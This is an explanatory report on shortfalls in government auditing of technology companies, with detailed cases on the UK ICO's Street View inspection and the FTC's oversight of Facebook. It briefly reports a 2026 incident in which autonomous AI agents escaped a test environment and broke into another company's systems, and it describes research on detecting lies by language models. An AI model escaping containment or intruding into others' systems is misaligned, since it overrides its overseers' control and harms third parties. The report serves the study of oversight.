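# Government shortfalls in auditing technology companies: past cases and what they suggest for frontier AI

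## What a public body needs to audit a technology company

Governments audit technology companies to find out whether their products and conduct comply with the law or match the companies' own claims. A data protection authority may inspect a company's servers, a road-safety agency may examine the software in a car, and since 2023 several governments have set up institutes that test AI models. An audit here means any check of a company's systems, records or claims against a standard by someone other than the people who made them. This includes evaluations, inspections and continuous monitoring.

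Some of these checks have gone badly, and a common explanation is that the public auditors lacked what the job needed. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) says that shortfalls in public bodies' capacity, competence and access have limited AI auditing. It cites Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) on how US federal agencies carried out AI policy, Groves and colleagues (2024) on New York City's audit law for hiring algorithms, and a 2024 Politico article on the UK government's dealings with the big AI companies. The paper does not test this claim, which introduces its estimate that a country like the US needs hundreds of full-time staff to audit advanced AI. Its own research compared who audits whom in nine industries, and it says it did not measure how well the audits worked or establish causes, so the evidence for the claim has to come from the three cited sources and any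 other cases that support it.

### The three stages of an audit

Stein and colleagues divide every audit into three stages: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Suppose the maker of a navigation app promises to delete each user's location history after 30 days, and a regulator wants to check whether it does. The regulator first has to decide whether deletion must cover backups and copies held by advertising partners. It also has to decide how many accounts to check and whether the company may know in advance which ones. To collect evidence, inspectors search the live database and the backups for old records, read the deletion code, and ask the engineers what happens when it crashes. If they find old records for 40 of 2,000 accounts, someone must judge whether those 40 point to a temporary fault or to a promise the company never meant to keep, whether to test further,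 and what the company has to fix.

An audit of an AI model can work the same way. In Stein and colleagues' example, the auditor first chooses or builds benchmark tests for the risk in question. Running the model through them can take a good deal of engineering. The auditor then interprets the scores and decides whether to test more.

A mistake at the first stage can spoil the rest without anyone noticing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests face-recognition software from many vendors. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that NIST did not measure differences between demographic groups in those tests until 2019, after an audit by outside researchers, called Gender Shades, had drawn attention to them. For years NIST had overlooked that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be falsely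 identified. The paper attributes this to limited audit capacity, but by its own account NIST already had a test programme and the vendors' software. NIST had not asked whether the results differed between groups, and a larger staff might or might not have thought to ask.

### Capacity, competence, access and authority

Capacity means the staff, money and equipment a public body can use for an audit. Regulators usually count staff in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person's full-time work for a year. If the regulator in the example has two inspectors for 300 companies, the most likely failure is that nobody ever checks the navigation app. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in fields from finance to health care and found that public agencies with limited capacity cannot inspect everyone, so they tend to inspect after a complaint or where a rough estimate suggests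 high risk.

Technical competence is the skill to understand the system and judge the evidence about it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) lists what an AI auditor should know, from statistics and software engineering to corporate governance and law, which is more than one person is likely to have learned. Inspectors without the skill might run the database search that the company's engineers suggest, find no old records, and wrongly conclude that none exist because they didn't think to check the backups. Courts that review US agencies' own use of AI have the same weakness, according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026): judges can confirm that an agency produced its documents and followed its procedures, but not that the documents are accurate or the procedures adequate.

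More money does not quickly fix a lack of technical expertise. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that governments struggle to hire technical specialists of any kind, and that few fields have fiercer competition for them than AI. This is a good reason to consider competence separately from capacity. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scheme for scoring AI policies, combines funding, staffing and expertise in a single criterion, so a body with a large budget and no engineers would be hard to score.

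Information access is the practical ability to see the data, code, models, documents and people that an audit needs. A company that gives inspectors only a written deletion policy and a demonstration account has given them almost nothing to test. Outside investigators had only narrow access after a 2026 incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven pre-agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. More staff would have made up for the short visit but not for these restrictions.

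Legal authority is the power to demand information, order changes and impose penalties. Without it, the inspectors in the example may be refused entry, or may find the leftover records but be unable to make the company delete them. NTIA's *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), part of a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, quotes the policy researcher Alex Engler on four things many US agencies lack: the authority to make companies retain data, code and documentation, the authority to subpoena that material, the technical ability to audit, and the authority to set rules. Three of these are legal powers. Without the first, a company could lawfully delete its logs before an audit, however skilled the agency's engineers were.

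Authority and access overlap, but a public body can have one without the other. A regulator that can issue subpoenas may receive a million files it cannot make sense of. A company may also voluntarily give excellent access to a regulator that lacks this power, but it can stop cooperating at any time.

### Who does the auditing

Public bodies do not have to do all of this themselves. Stein and colleagues sort auditors into four kinds, with these idealised traits:

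| Auditor | Independence | Resources | Competence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | Answers to the public; does not need the company's business | Slow to grow or redirect | Grows if the public cares about the risk | Legal mandates and security clearances |
| Private auditor that a public body appoints | Wins repeat work through quality | Slow, because of tendering | Specialist experts | Depends on security clearance |
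| Private auditor that the company chooses | Has reason to be lenient, to win repeat work | A flexible market of firms | Specialist experts | Depends on security clearance |
| Internal auditor | Shares the company's interests | Available at once | Knows the product well | Already inside |

Private audit firms can take on specialists faster than a government department as demand rises, but a firm that hopes to have its contract renewed has a motive to go easy on the client. Another weakness is that companies may control what auditors publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, out of concern for trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight* (2026).

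Internal auditors know the most about a company but are the least free to disclose what they find. Raji and colleagues cite Google's dismissal of researchers on its AI team who had written critically about large language models, and reports that Facebook suppressed its researchers' internal warnings about bias and misinformation. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses governance researcher Jonas Schuett's related concern that genuine independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving companies still run by their founders.

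A public body is not necessarily independent either. Stein and colleagues list politicisation, corruption and officials' hopes of a later job in the industry as exceptions to their own scheme. Politicisation is a current concern in the US. In late 2026, officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models, were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

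Everyday terms for audit arrangements are used inconsistently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) calls an auditor "external" if the company hires it, while Raji and colleagues exclude anyone who has a contract with the company from external oversight. Asking who chose the auditor and who pays it is safer than relying on the label.

Regulators often mix the four kinds. Handing part of the checking to the company or to a private body is usually called delegation. In the industries that Stein and colleagues compared, public bodies did most of the checking themselves in nuclear cybersecurity and aviation, where the possible harm is great. They left most of it to private parties for radio devices and company accounts, where there are many more products or firms to check and the possible harm is smaller.

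### Black boxes, white boxes and frontier AI

Debates over auditors' access to AI models use terms borrowed from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor sends a model inputs and studies the outputs, much as an ordinary user does. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines white-box access as also letting the auditor examine the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and activations (the values inside it while it works on an input), and train it further to see what behaviour that brings out. Grey-box access lies between the two. The paper also describes a separate category, outside-the-box access, which covers the training data, source code, documentation and results of the company's own tests.

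They compare black-box auditing to judging a program without reading its source code. No one can try every input, so auditors mostly find the faults they thought to look for, and a company that knows the tests can adjust the model's answers on those cases. Cen and Alur view the method more favorably. They consider black-box access the minimum any auditor should have, because it yields evidence that can be clearly attributed to the system and does not expose trade secrets. They concede that it cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer follows good practice.

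Which side is right seems to depend on what the auditor wants to know. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how far into a model each one could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. When the task was to estimate whether a simple classifier treated two groups differently, more queries and a larger auditor helped most, and seeing inside the classifier added little. Internal access was decisive for catching a developer who had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. The auditors also tried to spot lies by four language models. Most of the gain there came from the first internal layer the auditor could see, although for one model, Mistral, seeing further layers continued to help. The best-equipped auditors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on other kinds, on a scale where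 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The largest model in that experiment had 72 billion parameters and the lies came from a benchmark, so the figures may not apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. The systems that meet this definition change over time, so a regulator that has learned to test one generation of models soon faces another. Companies also keep changing models after release, and an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, and at the highest an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026 it placed the best current practice at level one and judged levels three and four not yet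 feasible.

### Nine cases and the rival explanations

Nine cases are relevant to the claim that governments fall short in auditing technology companies. Five concern older technology: the UK data protection regulator and Google's Street View cars, the US Federal Trade Commission and Facebook, Ireland's Data Protection Commission and the largest platforms, German financial regulators and the payments company Wirecard, and US road-safety regulators and vehicle software. The other four concern AI: New York City's law on hiring algorithms, the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and the European Commission's AI Office. An official inquiry, a peer-reviewed study or sound press reporting supports each account, so none relies only on what the company or the regulator said.

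That standard of evidence skews the sample toward failures, which leave more records than successes. When an inspection works, the company usually fixes the fault and nobody commissions an inquiry. Brundage and colleagues mention safety problems that British and American government testers found in AI models and that the developers dealt with before release. Successes of this sort get only a line or two in the literature. The nine well-documented cases can therefore show how a failure came about, but not how often public audits fail.

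These cases may also have other causes, so it is useful to ask whether more staff, better skills or fuller access would have changed the outcome. Sometimes the law is weak. Goyal and colleagues note that California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, did not oblige OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, because it covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. More inspectors would not have changed that. Sometimes a body has the people and the powers, but the politicians it answers to prefer that it not use them. Sometimes a regulator is captured and comes to serve the industry it oversees.

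In practice these causes overlap. A government that does not want an active regulator can keep the regulator's budget small, which from outside looks like an ordinary staff shortage. Companies can also lobby over the rules for access. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union on a draft of its AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. If lawmakers accept such an argument, auditors may later be unable to see the code because of a political decision.

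## The UK data protection regulator and Google Street View

From 2007, Google's Street View cars, which photographed streets for the company's maps, also logged the Wi-Fi networks they passed so that phones could use nearby networks to determine their location. In April 2010, Hamburg's data protection authority asked Google to audit this Wi-Fi data. A Google lawyer told Canadian MPs that the company had then found that its cars had also been storing payload data, the content people were sending and receiving, on unencrypted networks (House of Commons of Canada, *Evidence*, 2010).

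Google announced this on 14 May 2010 and called it a mistake. It said it held only fragments because the cars' equipment changed channels five times a second. Sayer, in *Google Street View Wi-Fi data included passwords, e-mail*, doubted that claim at the time because Wi-Fi networks ran at up to 54 megabits per second. At that speed, a network can send more than a megabyte in a fifth of a second, which is far larger than most emails.

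The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, had to find out whether the British data contained personal information. In July 2010 it said it had seen no meaningful personal information. It reversed that finding in November, after other regulators found whole emails and passwords.

### Two officials and one hard drive

Two ICO officials went to Google's London headquarters on 15 July, according to the New Statesman (2010). Robert Halfon, a Conservative MP, later asked in Parliament what technical qualifications they had. A minister replied that one was an assistant commissioner and the other a strategic liaison group manager, both with long experience of data protection law. Silicon UK's *ICO Named 'Keystone Kops' Over WiSpy Investigation* noted that the minister had mentioned no technical expertise, and reported that the visit lasted two and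 a half hours.

The assistant commissioner, Phil Jones, spoke more frankly after leaving the ICO. In *Privacy watchdog let Google cover its tracks*, a 2012 Sunday Times article, Jones admitted that neither official had the skill to analyse payload data. Jones said nobody else at the ICO did either, and that an outside contractor would have cost "many thousands of pounds".

SCL's *ICO and Google Street View* (2012) quotes at length a letter of June 2012 in which Google described the inspection. Google's staff connected a hard drive from one British car to a computer at the company's data centre in Belgium, and ICO officials viewed it remotely. A Google program called Codex turned the raw binary data into text, and the officials asked for keyword searches. Images came out as meaningless strings of characters. The ICO had agreed to this procedure in advance.

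Accounts differ on who chose the sample. Chris Kelly, another Conservative MP, said in a Commons debate that the officials had looked at data from "what Google chose to show them", as Parallel Parliament's *The Internet and Privacy* (2010) records. The minister told Halfon that the ICO's staff had selected the sample. Both accounts may be partly right, if the officials chose the search terms and Google supplied the drive. It is not clear who picked that car from the British fleet.

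On 29 July the ICO announced that the information it had seen contained no "meaningful personal details that could be linked to an identifiable person", as Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Data Protection E-news* (2010) reported. The ICO thought Google was unlikely to have captured much personal data. But it conceded that it had seen only samples, and that regulators who analysed all the data from their own countries might find more.

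### What the French and Canadian regulators did

France's regulator, the CNIL, had already found more. Its inspectors visited Google on 19 May, five days after the announcement, according to the law firm Hunton's *French Data Protection Authority Investigates Google Street View*. Hunton's *French Data Protection Authority Levies Record Fine Against Google* reports that the CNIL also ordered Google to hand over a copy of all the personal data the cars had collected over Wi-Fi. Sayer writes that from 4 June CNIL staff examined data on two hard disks and through a secure connection to Google's servers. On 17 June, four weeks before the ICO's visit, the CNIL announced that it had found email passwords and extracts from messages. The British officials therefore had good reason to expect the same kinds of data.

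Canada's inspection began four days after the British one. According to the preliminary findings of the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, two technical analysts spent 19 and 20 July at Google's headquarters in California. They began with an automated search for patterns typical of personal information, which returned 787 email headers and 678 phone numbers, among other things. Such a search can pick up irrelevant strings and miss personal information, so they checked five examples of each type by hand. They stopped at five to avoid reading more private messages than necessary.

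They found names, home addresses, chat sessions and an email containing a username and password for a server. They also found a list of people with their phone numbers, addresses and medical conditions. A search for credit card and social insurance numbers produced too many false matches to be useful, and the commissioner's office said it could not rule out that the data contained them.

Canada's privacy regulator depended on Google almost as much as the British one did. Andrew Patrick, one of the two analysts, told a parliamentary committee that Google had explained its proprietary storage formats and how to search them (House of Commons of Canada, *ETHI Committee Meeting*, 2010). His team wanted only to find examples of personal information "and then to stop", so it too relied on a sample. The privacy commissioner could not impose fines, and the office's general counsel told the committee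 that some European regulators had stronger powers.

Canada and the UK each sent two people, so the number of inspectors does not explain the different results. The Canadian pair had technical training, two days instead of a few hours, and access to all the Canadian data instead of one car's drive. It is hard to say how much each difference mattered, but the training probably affected both the time and the access. Someone who knows how to search a large dataset is more likely to ask for all of it and for enough time to search it.

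### How a company-controlled sample can mislead

A small sample can easily miss something rare, even if nobody interferes with it. Suppose that one record in 1,000 on a drive contains a readable email. An inspector who opens 200 records at random has about an 82% chance of seeing none, and would have to open about 3,000 to reduce that chance to 5%. The Canadian analysts came close to being misled this way. All five of the emails they first checked by hand were cut short, which fitted Google's account that it had collected fragments. They found complete emails only later, while checking other items such as phone numbers.

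This arithmetic assumes that the inspector draws the records at random from everything the company holds. If the company supplies the drive, the inspector cannot tell how typical it is. A car would have recorded little if it spent the month on country roads or in a district where most households had a password on their Wi-Fi. An engineer might connect a drive from such a car only because it was the easiest to reach, but a company with something to hide could also choose it deliberately, and the inspection would look the same either way.

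Hosting the data gives the company further influence, because inspectors see only what its software displays. Codex could show a photograph as random characters, for example, and an official without technical training might not know that they could be an image. Google said in its letter that other European authorities had inspected data through the same program, so Codex is unlikely to fully explain the ICO's result.

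Nobody has shown that Google tampered with the British sample. The ICO reopened the case in June 2012 and asked why the sample had not contained the kinds of data that Google later admitted collecting, according to Out-Law, a law firm's news service. Google denied having "pre-prepared" the drive and said that its staff had never examined the payload data on it, before or after the visit. If that is true, neither Google nor the ICO knew whether the drive was representative.

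A regulator that holds its own copy of the data, as the CNIL did, can draw its own samples, use its own tools and repeat the search if new evidence appears. But it still may not learn why the company collected the data. The CNIL's executive director complained that Google had not handed over the source code of the devices in the cars, according to EDRi's *French DPA fines Google for its Street View case with 100k Euro*. The CNIL fined Google €100,000 in March 2011 for failing to comply with its orders.

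### The reversal and the reopened case

In October 2010 the Canadian commissioner issued her preliminary findings, and a Google vice-president acknowledged on the company's blog that the cars had captured entire emails and passwords. On 3 November the ICO announced a significant breach of the Data Protection Act. In its letter to Google, which beSpacific quotes, the ICO inferred that it was "possible" the British data also contained entire emails, because the British cars had carried the same equipment as cars in countries where regulators had found such emails.

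David Smith, the deputy commissioner, admitted that the ICO had spent less time searching than others. He also told reporters that the ICO had always meant to base its final judgement on the work of regulators in countries such as Germany and Canada, and that repeating their deeper enquiries would be a poor use of resources, according to Daily Research News Online. Sharing the work makes sense for a small regulator, but it does not explain why the ICO issued a reassuring statement in July, six weeks after the French regulator had reported finding passwords.

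Google signed an undertaking to improve its privacy procedures, without admitting liability, and agreed to an ICO audit. It also began deleting the British data, with the ICO's approval, while France, Germany, the Netherlands and Canada had ordered it to preserve theirs. Ed Vaizey, then a culture minister, told the Commons that deletion was normally best practice after such a breach. Deletion protected the people whose messages Google had recorded, but it also meant that nobody could properly recheck the July finding.

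The US authorities took longer to establish what had happened. The Federal Trade Commission dropped its inquiry in October 2010 after Google promised better privacy controls. In April 2012 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reported that an engineer had deliberately designed the software to collect payload data and had told colleagues, including a senior manager. Google replied that the few people who might have noticed warning signs had sworn that they did not know of the collection until May 2010. Out-Law reported that the FCC called Google's supervision of the project "minimal" but fined it only $25,000, for its poor responses to the inquiry.

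The FCC report led the ICO to reopen its case in June 2012. A month later Google wrote that it had failed to delete a small portion of the payload data, according to The Next Web's *Google finds its UK Street View data* (2012). This gave the ICO a second chance to examine British data. Its staff found no personal data "in an intelligible form" in the web and email traffic on the disks, although some network names included people's names. TechWeekEurope obtained these details through a freedom of information request and reported them in *Exposed* (2013). The findings give some support to the ICO's original judgement, but the disks held only the data that had survived, so they are weak evidence about the rest.

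The same reply showed that the ICO was still relying on Google's word. None of its staff or contractors had seen the "quarantined cages" where Google said it kept the data. The ICO also accepted Google's assurance that the company had never used the data, and was not sure whether it could have checked this.

In June 2013 the regulator issued an enforcement notice, which made any further failure to comply a contempt of court. It blamed poor management and found "insufficient evidence" that Google as a company had intended to collect the data, according to Out-Law. Google then deleted the remaining data, and this time a consulting firm, Stroz Friedberg, verified the deletion.

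### The ICO's defence and what changed

Halfon, an MP, called the ICO's response "lamentable" in the October 2010 Commons debate, and later compared the office to the Keystone Kops, the bungling policemen of silent film. He asked how it could spend £13 million on public relations over ten years but not find the resources for a proper investigation.

Brewster reports in *ICO Google investigation was 'non-technical'* that the ICO answered that its staff were experienced data protection experts, qualified to judge whether the information was personal and whether Google had broken the law. This was a fair description of their legal expertise. The problem arose earlier, in collecting the evidence, because the officials could judge only what the searches had found.

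The ICO's limited powers were also cited in its defence. It had gained the power to fine companies up to £500,000 only in April 2010, and Vaizey told MPs that it could not fine Google for this breach. That explains why Google was not fined, but not the ICO's July finding. Halfon pointed out that the ICO had not mentioned insufficient powers in its first statement, and Canada's regulator found the emails without any power to fine.

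Jones's defence was that Google seemed unlikely to use the data, nobody appeared to be at risk, and other cases deserved the money more. That is reasonable for a regulator with a small budget, but it assumes that the data was harmless, which is what the visit was supposed to check. A few days of a forensic analyst's time would probably have changed the July finding, and even Jones put the cost only in the thousands.

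Some critics suspected that the ICO was too close to Google. Stephen McCartney, a manager at the ICO, had left to become Google's UK privacy manager. Halfon's (2012) parliamentary motion, *Google And The Information Commissioner's Office*, noted reports that he had worked on the Street View investigation. The ICO denied this. The ICO's lack of technical skill explains the July result well enough, whether or not it was too close to Google.

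The ICO tried to fill the gap. By 1 November 2010 it had advertised for a technology adviser and planned a panel of industry experts, according to *The ICO's latest position on Google Street View*. Its technology team on the reopened case had three people. That figure is from 2013, so it doesn't show the ICO's technical strength in 2026.

The ICO's legal powers have grown considerably since 2010, when it could audit a private company only with the company's consent. In 2018 it needed a court warrant to search the offices of the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Two months later, the Data Protection Act 2018 took effect, which let the ICO impose audits on private companies and raised the maximum fine to 4% of worldwide turnover for the largest firms. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added powers to compel interviews and to demand a report from an expert whom the ICO approves and the company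 pays. Such a report could supply the technical skill that was missing in 2010, though the ICO would still need someone who could tell whether the expert had searched the right data.

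## The US Federal Trade Commission and Facebook

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relied on reports from company-paid experts long before the UK gave the ICO the power to demand them. The US has no general privacy law, so the FTC usually brings privacy cases by arguing that a company deceived its users. It settled such a case with Facebook (now Meta) in 2011. Three times between 2013 and 2017, an accounting firm hired by Facebook told the FTC that the company's privacy controls worked. In the same years, app developers were collecting data about tens of millions of people who had never installed their apps.

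### How a consent order works

A consent order is a settlement with legal force. FTC staff investigate and draft a complaint, and the company accepts terms, usually without admitting that it broke the law. The commissioners publish the agreement for 30 days of public comment before they make it final. The FTC can rarely fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek a penalty for each later violation of the order.

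Privacy groups had complained about Facebook since 2009. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) recounts the FTC's objection that Facebook let users limit their posts to friends but still passed the information to the developers of any apps those friends installed. To stop this, users had to find a separate page of app settings, which people who used no apps had little reason to open. David Vladeck, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau at the time, later said that Facebook was not keeping track of the developers, according to Frontline's *Flashback Inside Facebook's First Tangle with the FTC*.

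The order became final in August 2012. It prohibited Facebook from misleading users about who could see their data and required a "comprehensive privacy program". An independent assessor chosen by Facebook had to report on the programme after 180 days and then every two years for 20 years.

Gray (2018), who had worked at the FTC, recalls in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* that many people hoped these reports would make up for the agency's limited resources. According to Gray, the FTC's enforcement chief, James Kohm, predicted that a single check might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Kohm also said the FTC did not want an auditor who would rubber-stamp a company's procedures.

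### Three favourable reports

Facebook hired PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). In a letter accompanying the first report, Facebook (2013) told the FTC that 13 assessors had spent 15 weeks at its headquarters and held more than 65 meetings. That team was about a third the size of the FTC's entire privacy division a few years later, so understaffing does not explain what PwC missed. PwC concluded in that report, and again in 2015 and 2017, that the controls were working with "sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance of privacy.

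PwC's conclusion meant less than it seemed to, because these assessments certified that a company met a standard it had set itself. An audit normally applies criteria fixed in advance, as IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* explains. PwC instead performed an attestation, in which managers write down claims about their company and the accountant checks whether they hold. Facebook's managers wrote nine of these claims, called "assertions", and Facebook (2015) told the FTC that it had 61 controls to support them.

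One assertion was that Facebook gave developers personal information only for purposes it had described to users, and with their "implicit or explicit consent". Suppose a user's friend installed a quiz app, and the app's developer received the user's information. Facebook could treat the user as having implicitly consented because its policies mentioned such sharing and the user had never switched it off. An assessor could then confirm the assertion, even though the FTC had originally called this kind of sharing deceptive.

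Gray considers the method circular, because PwC based its opinion on the programme that management had described. She quotes a security expert who compared it to a high-jumper designing the bar as well as jumping over it. Facebook told the FTC that it had drawn on the accounting profession's own privacy principles and on its work with Ireland's data protection regulator, but Gray found little of those principles in the nine assertions. She also found no sign that Facebook had mapped where users' data went, inside and outside the company. Without such a map, an assessor has little chance of noticing that data has gone somewhere it should not.

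She worked from published versions with more than 50 pages of controls, tests and results blacked out, so PwC may have done more than she could see. PwC wrote that it had inspected evidence rather than relying only on managers' answers. Even sound tests could have missed the problem, because they measured Facebook against its own list.

PwC did find one weakness in 2013. Facebook let makers of phones and other devices retrieve users' data, but PwC saw only "limited evidence" that Facebook had checked whether the manufacturers followed its data policy, according to Engadget's *Facebook didn't check how phone makers handled the user data it shared* (2018). In response, Facebook changed the control to require only that manufacturers agree to the policy, and PwC found no exceptions in its next two assessments, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019).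 The FTC received PwC's warning in 2013, but the public learned of it in 2018, from a letter Facebook had sent to Senator Ron Wyden.

### Cambridge Analytica

The best-known leak came through a survey app made by Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, who told users that the data was for academic use. About 270,000 people took the survey, but the app also collected data about their friends, for a total of as many as 87 million people. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, which worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. EPIC, a privacy group that had helped bring the original complaints, points out that Kogan built the app during the period covered by PwC's second report.

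Facebook's executives learned in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had the data, according to CBS News' *Audit Cleared Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks*. PwC's third report, which covered February 2015 to February 2017, still found the controls effective (Engadget, *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017*, 2018). The published version is too heavily redacted to show whether anyone had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica.

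The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Facebook kept other things from its assessor, PwC. Facebook did not vet developers before giving them data and only required them to tick a box agreeing to its rules, so users' privacy depended on how it enforced those rules. According to the complaint, when developers broke the rules, Facebook based how severely and quickly it acted partly on how much money they brought in, and it never told PwC. Facebook settled without admitting or denying this. An assessor could have looked for the practice anyway, for instance by choosing 50 developers who had broken the rules and comparing how Facebook treated each.

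Anyone at the FTC with a Facebook account could have noticed some of the alleged violations without an assessor's help. Around the time of the settlement, Facebook added a warning to its privacy settings page that friends could share a user's information with apps. It removed the warning about four months after the order took effect, while the sharing continued. Finding other alleged violations would have required access to Facebook's contracts or systems. Facebook announced in 2014 that developers would lose access to friends' data, but it made private arrangements that let dozens of them keep it after April 2015, some until June 2018.

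The FTC's staff did ask questions. In September 2013 an FTC lawyer complained by email that Facebook had refused to answer questions on a call, "essentially making the call a waste of time", according to documents that EPIC obtained. In June 2015 the FTC noticed that PwC had left out companies that Facebook had bought but still ran separately, and asked for PwC to verify in detail what the assessment had covered. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook forwarded it to the FTC. PwC confirmed that independently run affiliates had been outside the assessment's scope, and offered to speak to FTC staff directly. The FTC asked a similar question in 2017, and PwC wrote a short letter saying that Facebook's explanation was consistent with PwC's report.

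EPIC sees these exchanges as evidence that the FTC was too timid to use its powers. Gray points out that the order required Facebook to keep any material that called its compliance into question and to answer the FTC's inquiries within ten days, so the FTC could have done its own assessment. That would have required staff as well as resolve, and it is unclear from the letters which the FTC lacked.

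By contrast, the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), was willing to search Cambridge Analytica in March 2018 but needed a warrant. The ICO had demanded records on 7 March and was not satisfied with the response. On 19 March the information commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, announced that she would seek a warrant. Auditors from Stroz Friedberg, whom Facebook had hired, were already in Cambridge Analytica's London offices that evening, and left at the ICO's request. The High Court granted the warrant on 23 March, and 18 ICO officers searched the offices overnight. Denham's announcement had given the company four days' notice, during which it could have destroyed evidence.

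### The FTC's privacy staff

In April 2019 the FTC's chairman, Joseph Simons, told House leaders that the agency had only 40 employees working on privacy and data security, as The Hill's *FTC says it only has 40 employees overseeing privacy and data security* reported. A year later the FTC (2020) gave Congress a figure of 40 to 45 for its privacy division, and compared this with regulators in much smaller countries:

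| Body | Staff | Population | Staff per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC privacy division | 40–45 | about 330 million | 0.1 |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | 722 | 66 million | 11 |
| Irish Data Protection Commissioner | about 180 | 4.8 million | 38 |

The comparison exaggerates the gap. The foreign figures cover whole organisations, which also supervise how public bodies use personal data. The American figure leaves out staff who work on privacy elsewhere in the FTC, including a separate enforcement division that monitored the orders against Facebook, Google, Twitter, Microsoft and Uber. Even so, the FTC told Congress it needed more people to check compliance with existing orders.

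The report was vaguer about technical competence. It said that another division employed "several technologists" and that the agency hired outside experts for particular cases. The FTC also wanted to study the big internet platforms, but said that it had only about 40 people for all its privacy enforcement, rulemaking, workshops and studies. Britain's competition regulator had used 25 to 30 people on a single study of how online platforms used data.

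Congress received several proposals for closing the gap. In 2021 the FTC asked for money to hire at least 100 more people for privacy work, according to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Reports to Congress on Data Security and Privacy Priorities* (2021). The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, which Congress did not pass, would have required companies to assess the effects of their automated decisions. It would also have added 50 posts in a new Bureau of Technology and 25 in enforcement.

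### The $5 billion order

The FTC began investigating Facebook in March 2018, after press reports about Cambridge Analytica. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, which was about a month of its 2018 revenue and the largest privacy penalty any company had faced.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) changed the rules for assessments. Facebook still selects the assessor, but an FTC official must approve the choice. No finding may rely primarily on assertions by Facebook's management, and the assessor must identify the evidence for each finding and explain why it is sufficient. Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor. The FTC can demand the assessor's working documents within ten days, and the assessor cannot withhold them as confidential or legally privileged. The assessments also expressly cover WhatsApp,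 the messaging service that Facebook bought in 2014.

The order also puts pressure on Facebook's leadership. A committee of independent directors meets the assessor every quarter, partly without managers present, and Facebook cannot dismiss the assessor without the committee's approval. Mark Zuckerberg must certify each quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order. If Facebook confirms that an outside party has misused the data of 500 or more users, it must report this to the FTC and the assessor within 30 days.

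The first report under the new rules, written by another consulting firm, Protiviti, was very different from PwC's. *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'* (Swift, 2021) reports that the 230-page assessment found "gaps and weaknesses" that would take substantial further work to fix. Protiviti said that it had not relied on management's assertions, and it used principles from NIST instead of a list written by Facebook. *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (Protti, 2021) gives Facebook's view that the order had improved virtually every part of its approach to privacy.

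The stricter terms probably contributed more to the franker report than any increase in the FTC's capacity, since the agency still had only a few dozen privacy staff. The change of assessment firm and the intense scrutiny of Facebook may also have contributed. The public cannot judge the findings in detail because Facebook and the FTC redacted the specific weaknesses before releasing the report.

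In May 2023 the FTC cited the assessor's findings when it accused Meta of breaching the order and proposed to stop the company from profiting from data about users under 18. Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) replied that the company's privacy programme was working well and would have cost more than $5 billion by the end of that year.

### Twitter's order

Twitter had been under a similar order since 2011, after hackers took over accounts. The order required it to run a security programme and have an outside assessor examine it every two years. In 2022 Peiter Zatko, who had been Twitter's head of security until that January, alleged that the company had never complied. He told a Senate committee that the FTC was not equipped to oversee companies of this size and let them assess themselves. He said Twitter's managers feared France's data protection regulator,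 the CNIL, more than the FTC.

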